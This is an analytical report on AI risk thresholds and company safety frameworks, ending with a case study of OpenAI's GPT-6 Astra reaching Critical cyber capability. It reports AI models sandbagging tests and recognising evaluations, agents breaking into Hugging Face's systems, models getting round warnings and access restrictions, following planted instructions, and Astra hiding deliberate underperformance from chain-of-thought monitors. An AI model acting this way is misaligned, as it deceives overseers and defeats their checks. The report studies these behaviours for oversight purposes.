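They also give an example from the law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that he would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine. Some courts would nevertheless hold all five owners liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness that all of them helped to cause. An AI company makes much the same argument when it says that its rivals would cause the harm anyway.

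The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts comparisons with other models more readily. It regards the added risk as minimal if an open-weight model only copies capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, and it recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This is a reasonable way to allocate testers' time but a poor way to decide whether a release is acceptable, because the publisher of an open-weight model, unlike the owner of a closed one, cannot withdraw it later. The framework itself acknowledges that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow.

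Recreating the internet of 2023 for a trial gets harder every year, which makes a fixed baseline less practical. Companies could still use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model is too dangerous, and also report how the model compares with current ones. A company that compared a new model only with current ones would be using a standard that it and its rivals had already lowered.

### Models that recognise tests

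All these rules assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Raman and colleagues devote a case study to models that deceive their evaluators, because such deception would undermine the thresholds in every other area. A model might deliberately do badly on a weapons test, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer would then release the model widely, and a terrorist could use the ability that the test missed.

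The Berkeley researchers found no dependable way to detect such deception directly. Researchers had given a model a hidden scratchpad for its reasoning and caught it faking good behaviour, but a more capable model might work out that people read the scratchpad. Methods that look for signs of dishonesty inside the model were still at an early stage. The Berkeley researchers therefore proposed measuring a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which such deception requires.

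A model that guesses will be right about half the time. They suggest that a model which is right at least 60% of the time poses an intolerable risk, and that its developer should stop scaling it, unless there is strong evidence that its aims match the developer's. They have little confidence in the figure, and they identify a serious weakness, which is that a model could hide its ability by answering at random and so stay below the threshold.

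Models seem to have passed this threshold soon afterwards, if they had not already. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. It measured this by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best.

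These scores imply a minimum percentage of correct answers. With equal numbers of test and real transcripts and the best possible cut-off, an AUROC of 0.76 means at least 65% correct, and 0.89 means at least 77%. By this calculation, all 12 models were above 60%. Applied literally, the rule would have required their developers to stop scaling or to produce strong evidence of alignment.

The experiment shows only what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues chose the questions that best brought out each model's ability, and they treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Some tests may be easy to recognise because real users' messages rarely read like exam questions.

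Other evidence suggests that models notice they are being tested without being asked. According to Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of one set of runs. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represent test prompts and real ones differently internally, regardless of what they write in their answers. Several groups have also altered these internal signals and seen the models' safety-related behaviour change, which is the best reason to take the problem seriously.

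The 60% threshold is nevertheless based on the wrong measure, because recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way afterwards. A better threshold would measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it believes that nobody is testing it. Developers could estimate this by making tests more realistic, or by repeating tests with the model's internal signals of recognition suppressed. Until they can do so reliably, Li and colleagues' advice to publish recognition scores next to safety results is sound, and a high score is a good reason for a wider margin of safety.

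### Misinformation and the limits of a threshold

The other long case study is about false information that a model produces without anyone intending to deceive. Raman and colleagues would treat it as intolerable when it causes immediate, severe harm that rapid spread could make worse, as false claims about vaccines could during a pandemic. An error about house plants matters much less, so they want separate limits for each use.

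The proposal divides the risk from false information into how often a model produces it and how much harm it does. For frequency, it recommends checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that claims to be 90% sure should be right about 90% of the time. For harm, a regulator would consider how severe and reversible the effects are and how far the information spreads. One scale the proposal mentions has six levels, from a claim that stays within one community to one that provokes a policy response.

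Where errors are serious, a regulator could adopt limits used for other products. The researchers mention a common standard for medical devices of 95% reliability with 95% confidence, which a model could meet by answering 59 randomly chosen questions without a mistake. For emergency injectors, they cite a limit of one failure in 100,000. Meeting that limit would take about 300,000 correct answers in a row. A computer can generate those answers quickly, but doctors would have to check them, and the result would hold only if the questions resembled those that patients ask.

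If a model is too unreliable for a sensitive use, the proposal would forbid that use, but the company could still develop the model and sell it for other purposes. This is a good rule for medical software, but it has little in common with the promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all. The researchers also ask whether it is already too late to set a threshold for misinformation, since some experts consider the persuasive effects of AI unacceptable today. If those experts are right, governments need a way to reduce an existing harm, which a threshold for future models would not provide.

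### How wide the list should be

Raman and colleagues deliberately widened their list. They argue that a focus on catastrophic and partly futuristic capabilities neglects harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests and discrimination in health care, and lets companies avoid responsibility for slow damage to democracy or equality. They think the cumulative effects of AI in important sectors are the more probable danger. Workshops held by the Global Call for AI Red Lines produced a similarly broad list.

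The objection to a wide list is that it dilutes the word "intolerable". If the word covers both a pandemic and a biased loan model, companies and governments may stop treating it as a reason to halt. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes intolerable risk thresholds as one of the few mechanisms by which companies might refuse to release a model. A threshold that every existing model has crossed cannot serve that purpose. Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments in 2024 for a narrower reason, saying that nobody yet understood the capability well enough.

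The researchers are right about present harms, and some of them, such as sexual images of children, are as intolerable as anything on the list. But the remedies they propose for discrimination and misinformation are mostly audits and bans on particular uses, which a regulator can impose without calling the model itself an intolerable risk. A promise to halt development works best for a danger that a developer can test for before release and that nobody could reverse afterwards. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control come closest to this. Jobs and discrimination need rules at least as urgently, but those rules should bind the employers, banks and hospitals that use a model as well as the company that built it.

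## What the company frameworks say

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Ten months later, eight of the twenty had not. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework at all: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices, but METR did not include either among the twelve signatories it credits with frameworks. The eight include all three Chinese signatories and the only French one.

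Many of the other twelve started late. Only about five companies can have had a framework at the start of 2025, because the number more than doubled during the year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated ten days after the summit opened, gave the threshold on one virology test as "X% (e.g. 15%)" and left the real thresholds to a later version.

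Little had changed for Mistral and Zhipu by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades nine leading AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The index does not cover the other six companies.

The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, so a company that makes no frontier models has an excuse. This excuse may cover Samsung, whose framework is about models small enough to run on a device. It is much less convincing for Zhipu and Mistral, which the institute counts among the world's leading developers.

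### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies have all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and xAI have conditions for halting deployment but not development, while Magic and Nvidia have them for development but not deployment. Naver has conditions for halting deployment but no capability threshold, and Cohere has none of the three.

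A framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break the Seoul pledge, since a company may base its thresholds on something else, such as an estimate of risk. Missing conditions for halting are harder to excuse, because the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks. By METR's count, fourteen of the twenty companies had no published framework that set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

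Cohere's framework mainly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Cohere sells to businesses and has good reason to worry about these, but it pledged a framework focused on severe risks.

Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since METR recorded which elements each one contained. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute did not assess G42 and Microsoft, the other two companies with all three elements.

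The institute has policy views. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company's overall grade depends partly on whether it agrees with the institute. But anyone can check the charge by comparing the old and new frameworks, and Meta's revision supports it.

### Meta: from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario that could end in catastrophe. If a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, the company would stop development. The word "uniquely" made this threshold hard to reach and verify. Testers would have had to show that attackers could not succeed without this model. Once two companies had equally capable models, arguably neither model would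 have "uniquely" enabled an attack.

Meta replaced the framework in April 2026, promising a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. A model is high risk if deploying it could make such a contribution, and critical risk if continued development alone could. The old phrase "uniquely enable" now appears only in a second criterion for critical risk, which applies to a model whose risk Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment.

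The new test is stricter about which models need safeguards, because a model's help can count as substantial even if an attacker could get it elsewhere. But Meta no longer says it will stop development of a critical model. It will continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. A later passage is more demanding, requiring safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Oddly, the rule on protecting the weights is looser for critical models than for high-risk ones, because for critical models it applies only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

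Meta promises a public report with every frontier release, including the model's risk rating and the evidence for it, so outsiders will at least have more to examine. One of its cyber scenarios is also fairly specific: a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software much faster or at much lower cost than a team of experts, who would need a month or more to find them. Testers could build an experiment around that. "Substantially" would be harder to test because Meta attaches no figure to it, and the company does not commit itself to a fixed set of tests.

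Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* says the company could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, met the high threshold for chemical and biological risk and for cybersecurity. If Meta treats such a model as high risk, it may deploy it only with safeguards it has tested and found sufficient.

### Google DeepMind: critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the company's critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This capability threshold is close to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. A trial could show how much the model helps novices with laboratory work, but not how many people would attempt an attack.

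Two other levels are about AI research. A model reaches the first if it can, at roughly the same cost, "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities. Google could test this by giving the model the work, although outsiders would have to rely on Google's report of the result. A model reaches the second once the company has used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. This level is a poor early warning because nobody can confirm that a model has reached it until the speedup has happened.

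Google DeepMind also has "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. The company refined its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added a lower tier of "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe.

One tracked level covers models that might deceive or evade their overseers. A model reaches it when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. This level is easier to apply than the critical level for weapons because the company has to show that its model could not undermine control, whereas for weapons somebody has to show that the model would lead to more harm.

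The consequences of reaching a "critical" level are less strict than the word suggests. Before Google DeepMind publicly releases a model at a critical level for misuse, the framework requires a safety case and the approval of "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. It requires neither for internal use or further development. Google DeepMind may continue developing the model if the model's security is adequate. The company may judge the security adequate if it matches what similar models have, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

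### Microsoft: four levels

Microsoft grades its models as low, medium, high or critical risk. The levels for CBRN weapons, as quoted by METR in December 2025, depend on who the model helps and what they could make with that help.

| Level | Help for an expert with a PhD | Help for someone less skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Some help with a known threat | Not specified |
| High | Meaningful uplift with a novel threat | Meaningful uplift with a known threat, for someone with a scientific or technical education |
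| Critical | Meaningful uplift with a highly dangerous novel threat | Significantly lower barriers to a known threat, for a low-skilled person |

This wording makes it clear whom testers should recruit. They would need people with PhDs to test for medium, and people with a general scientific education to test for high. But they would have to decide when "some" help becomes "meaningful" and which novel weapons are not "highly dangerous", so two competent teams could easily give the same model different grades.

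The low level has a different problem, because a model qualifies if it offers only public information or does not respond to questions about such attacks. A model that has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it could count as low risk, even if a jailbreak would bypass the refusal. The grade matters because Microsoft may deploy models at low or medium risk with appropriate safeguards, according to its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

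### xAI: benchmark numbers

xAI is the only one of these four companies that has based its thresholds on benchmark scores. In August 2025, xAI (2025) described quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) recorded two of them. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

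Anyone who has the questions can easily verify these thresholds. But the biology and chemistry questions are part of an internal benchmark that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, so most outsiders would have to rely on xAI's count.

The first threshold measures how often the model refuses, so a model that could design a pandemic virus would pass if it refused often enough. Allowing one answer in 20 is also generous to an attacker who keeps trying. If each rephrased request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, the attacker would have a better than even chance of success after 14 requests and a 90% chance after 45. Real requests are not independent, since a model may always refuse one question and always answer another, but the question it always answers may be the dangerous one.

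The honesty threshold is even weaker. xAI chose it as a measure of loss of control, but a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass.

It is also unclear what happens when a model fails. METR counted xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that no procedure connected a breach to a deployment decision, which made the thresholds effectively non-binding. xAI has rewritten the framework twice since August 2025. It wrote the December version to comply with Californian law (xAI, 2025). The latest version follows the European Union's code of practice (xAI, 2026) and is dated 30 June 2026, after the institute had finished collecting evidence.

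### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), six researchers at SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

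| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed.

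The scores rate what companies wrote in their frameworks, not what they do, so a careless company would outscore a careful one if its framework were better written. The SaferAI researchers scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. That subjectivity probably inflates the 54% figure, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favours scores that were too generous. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so companies can identify the specific scores they dispute.

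Low marks were also to be expected, because AI companies have had only a few years to develop their methods, while airlines and nuclear operators have had decades. The gap between 18% and 54% is therefore more informative than the shortfall from 100%, since each of the stronger commitments had already been made by at least one company in the industry.

### Weaker promises and rivals' models

The SaferAI researchers found that some companies made their commitments vaguer or weaker when they revised their frameworks, without clearly justifying the change. The Seoul text allows revisions if the company publishes its reasons. Unless a company lists each change and the reason for it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or given in to commercial pressure. Meta's revision illustrates this difficulty because it broadened the main test and removed the promise to stop.

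Several companies also assess their models' risk relative to competitors' models. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels for misuse by comparison with a world without generative AI, but it may consider other public models when it decides whether to release its own. So a model can cross a critical level and still be released because it adds little risk beyond that of models already available.

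*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that such comparisons with rivals' models could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI promises to announce when it relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, but Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk include no such promise, so the public might never learn that a rival's model had affected its decision.

Google DeepMind says it looks at its competitors because the security levels it recommends will have limited value to society unless the entire industry adopts them. That is a good reason to have a common standard, which no company can impose on the others, but a poor reason to let each company judge when its rivals' conduct excuses its own.

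### China's separate commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they promised to assess the safety of their models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix problems promptly. An updated version in July 2025 added the assessment of misuse in "frontier fields" and had five new signatories. None of these promises sets a point at which a company must stop.

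Chinese regulation addresses some of the same issues. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment mostly concerns content and conduct, such as socialist values, discrimination and individual rights, and does little to address catastrophic risks. Chinese regulators are evidently willing to use quantitative thresholds, however, since a 2025 national standard sets them for tests.

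This may explain why Zhipu has not written a framework. The Future of Life Institute gave it a D− for safety frameworks, one step below xAI, which has one. The Institute said the rating largely reflected China's regulatory environment, but it also criticised leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity" towards the risks of highly advanced AI.

The closest Chinese equivalent to the Western frameworks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit that did not sign the Seoul commitments. The lab wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and published it in July 2025 as an example for other developers. Under the framework, a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before continuing. A red line marks unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

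One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A good biology tutor probably does this to some extent, so the wording is too vague to apply without a test. The laboratory recommends public benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, which tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research. Anyone with access to a model can run these benchmarks on it, which is an advantage over xAI's internal questions. But a high score does not by itself show that a model could help someone make a weapon.

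### Vague words and premature numbers

Critics say wording like this prevents accountability. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" and also decides what is acceptable, it can hardly break its promise. The SaferAI researchers concluded that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own practice than at helping outsiders hold them to account. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and asked Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI to make theirs measurable.

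The companies reply that fixed numbers would be premature. Microsoft defended qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of frontier risks is still "nascent and evolving". It says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to expect significant revisions. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Meta does not fix its tests in advance because new ones keep appearing.

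xAI's thresholds are some evidence for this reply. When nobody knows which number corresponds to danger, a company that wants a number may choose one that is easy to measure and easy to meet. A precise threshold of 49% dishonesty protects people less than a vague one that a conscientious team takes seriously.

But immature science justifies only some of the vagueness. The largest gap in the SaferAI scores was in governance, where companies could already copy practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Companies do not need better virology tests to say who may stop a release or to keep a list of changes to their frameworks.

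A threshold can be checkable without being a probability. The SaferAI researchers accept qualitative conditions if they are measurable, and Meta's month of expert work is a promising start towards such a condition. Before testing each model, a company could also state which results would count as crossing the threshold, and it could change the tests for the next model as the science improves.

### Third-party compliance reviews

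Even a clear promise is of little use if nobody outside the company can tell whether it was kept. One remedy is a third-party compliance review, in which an independent organisation assesses whether a company follows its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning such reviews. It distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the company's use of it are good enough to control the risk.

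A reviewer can use the framework as it stands or first turn it into a list of specific controls. For Google DeepMind's rule about releasing a model that has reached a critical level, for example, the reviewer could check whether the company assessed the model before its first external release, wrote a safety case, and had the right people approve the case before the release date. Dated documents would show most of this, and interviews with staff could show whether the approval was a formality.

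Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a review, from minimalist to comprehensive. The two extremes differ a good deal.

| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm with domain experts |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports, interviews and technical systems |
| Published result | That a review took place | A summary report |
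| Effect of a failure | No delay to any release | Delay to certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would take little effort, but it would give the public almost no information. A company could fail its review, announce only that the review had taken place, and release its model on schedule. Companies might reasonably start with this version to learn how reviews work, as long as nobody treats the announcement as evidence of safety.

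A fuller review helps because people tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and because employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. Publishing the result could also reassure competitors that a company is keeping its promises, which matters when many companies justify their standards by pointing to one another.

The main objections are security and cost. Reviewers may see sensitive information about a company's defences or its unreleased models. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce the risk by limiting what each reviewer sees and recording which files they open.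 Fees and staff time are a bigger obstacle for small developers than for companies like Google.

Reviews may also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises to test every model with 400 novices can fail its review by using 390, while one that promises "appropriate" testing will probably pass. Regulators or customers who rely on such reviews would therefore need to read the framework too.

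Compliance reviews also cannot determine whether a company's judgement was sound. The imaginary companies Alder and Birch reached opposite decisions about equally capable models, yet both would pass because each followed its own procedure. An adequacy review would have to assess whether 5% or 20% of attackers would get through, and the reviewer would need to know as much about attackers and safeguards as the companies do.

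## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the model that reached it

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. It began releasing the model two days later. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development at that level unless it meets a condition. OpenAI had a reasonable case that it had met the condition, so the release may not have broken that commitment. It is less clear whether Critical ever represented a risk that OpenAI considered intolerable.

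### High and Critical

The 2025 framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI includes an area only if it can trace a plausible path to severe harm and measure the capabilities involved. The harm must also be beyond what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each area has a High threshold and a Critical threshold.

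| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | The model poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | With tools and no human help, the model can find zero-days "of all severity levels" and write working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal |
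| When safeguards must be in place | Before release, and for cybersecurity also before large-scale internal use | During development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |

A zero-day is a flaw that a software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. In a post written before it had a High model, OpenAI described High as including working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. Critical also involves zero-days, but the model must succeed without human help, at every level of severity, and against many systems, a number OpenAI has not specified.

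The self-improvement threshold is more exact. A model can reach Critical by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

### Who makes the finding

OpenAI's testers start with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. They give the model the best tools available and use a version that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get round refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

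The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as tests by outside experts. It weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not determine its decision. It also receives a second report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.

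The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to accept the residual risk and release the model. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for a year at a time, and can act without consulting them. A board committee can review a decision, and the board may reverse it. Outsiders test a model or its safeguards only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it.

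### What changed after 2023

The 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels, removed persuasion from the list of areas, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of topics for further research.

It also dropped the score given after safeguards, which had to be medium or below before a model could be released. In its list of changes, OpenAI called it a "flawed approach" to repeat capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on. This criticism is correct, because a jailbreak can bring back a capability that refusals hide. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately and asks whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

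The new method is better, but its result is harder to check. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to publicly defend a score of medium to release Astra. Under the 2025 rule, it only had to conclude that the remaining risk was small enough, and the framework does not specify how small that is.

The 2025 version also added the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI announces the change. Under a less noticeable provision, whenever the Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient, and this provision does not require OpenAI to announce anything. OpenAI did not invoke the rival clause in its announcements about Astra.

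### From High to Critical in seven months

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI also rated later models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

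On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

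Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the two-week pause had applied to reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant part of the work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the models it covered by about 20%. If the monitoring system raised its most serious alarm and staff could not dismiss it as false within 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the work.

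OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. It announced the Critical finding four days later.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for that finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

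Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them to run commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user account and gained full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can develop zero-day exploits, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems and at "all severity levels", because the published examples come from only a few programs. OpenAI seems to have given the higher rating despite that doubt, which is the right side to err on. The rating also has some benefit for OpenAI alongside its drawbacks, because it advertises how powerful the product is.

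### The safeguards OpenAI relied on

OpenAI had to guard against both attackers using Astra and Astra attacking something on its own. It restricted access to keep attackers from misusing the model. The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity work, including writing code to prove that a flaw is real, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got the full capabilities first, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and stop it, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

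OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably and to stay within its instructions. The table combines results from *Path to Astra* and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI ran most of these tests without the released product's additional protections.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
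| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target instead of solving the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |

Astra clearly behaves better than Sol. But if 8.5% of jailbreak attempts succeed, and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. OpenAI relies on filters and on monitoring of suspicious accounts to catch the jailbreaks that succeed. The comparison with Sol may also overstate Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's fixed sets of jailbreaks include prompts designed to defeat earlier models.

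The zero-failure results also need cautious interpretation. The planted-target test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, used only two targets. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to add that finding no failures in such tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. The 19% figure comes from mostly low-stakes situations, but it is uncomfortably high for a model that is dangerous partly because it might act without permission.

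### A model that is harder to monitor

Monitoring is the second line of defence if Astra misbehaves, and it has become less dependable. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before and while it acts. Astra has more control than Sol did over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose on a test of hazardous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect attempts by Astra to hide its abilities.

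These results show no sign that Astra hides its abilities unless told to. Monitors also do better when they have access to its actions as well as its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted target, such a monitor caught every successful attack, but Astra got past monitors of this kind in some other sabotage tasks.

These results matter for the thresholds Astra did not cross, because OpenAI's ratings of High in biology and below High in self-improvement both depend on the model trying its best in tests. The framework also requires the safeguards on a High or Critical model to withstand any ability to undermine them that testers discover. OpenAI discovered such an ability and released Astra anyway, arguing that it breaks restrictions less often than Sol. This argument concerns what the model tends to do, but the framework also covers what it can do.

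Outside testing of Astra was incomplete. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it succeeds. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, which is how the model would carry out a cyberattack. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, studied prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27% for Sol. Neither result shows how hard it would be for a skilled attacker to extract Astra's restricted abilities.

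### Did the release keep the rule?

If a model is Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified standards for safeguards and security adequate for that level. It must then keep the risk sufficiently low both during development and before release, but these requirements do not forbid releasing a Critical model.

On this reading, the framework worked. OpenAI raised the alarm before it was certain, paused training, accepted a large computing bill and delayed the model. *Path to Astra* states that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", which is the test the framework sets. OpenAI also published unflattering results about monitoring. A company that treated the threshold as a formality would probably not have held back its largest training run for weeks. The finding also led OpenAI to keep the most dangerous functions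 from most users, so the model the public got was not quite the one that had crossed the threshold.

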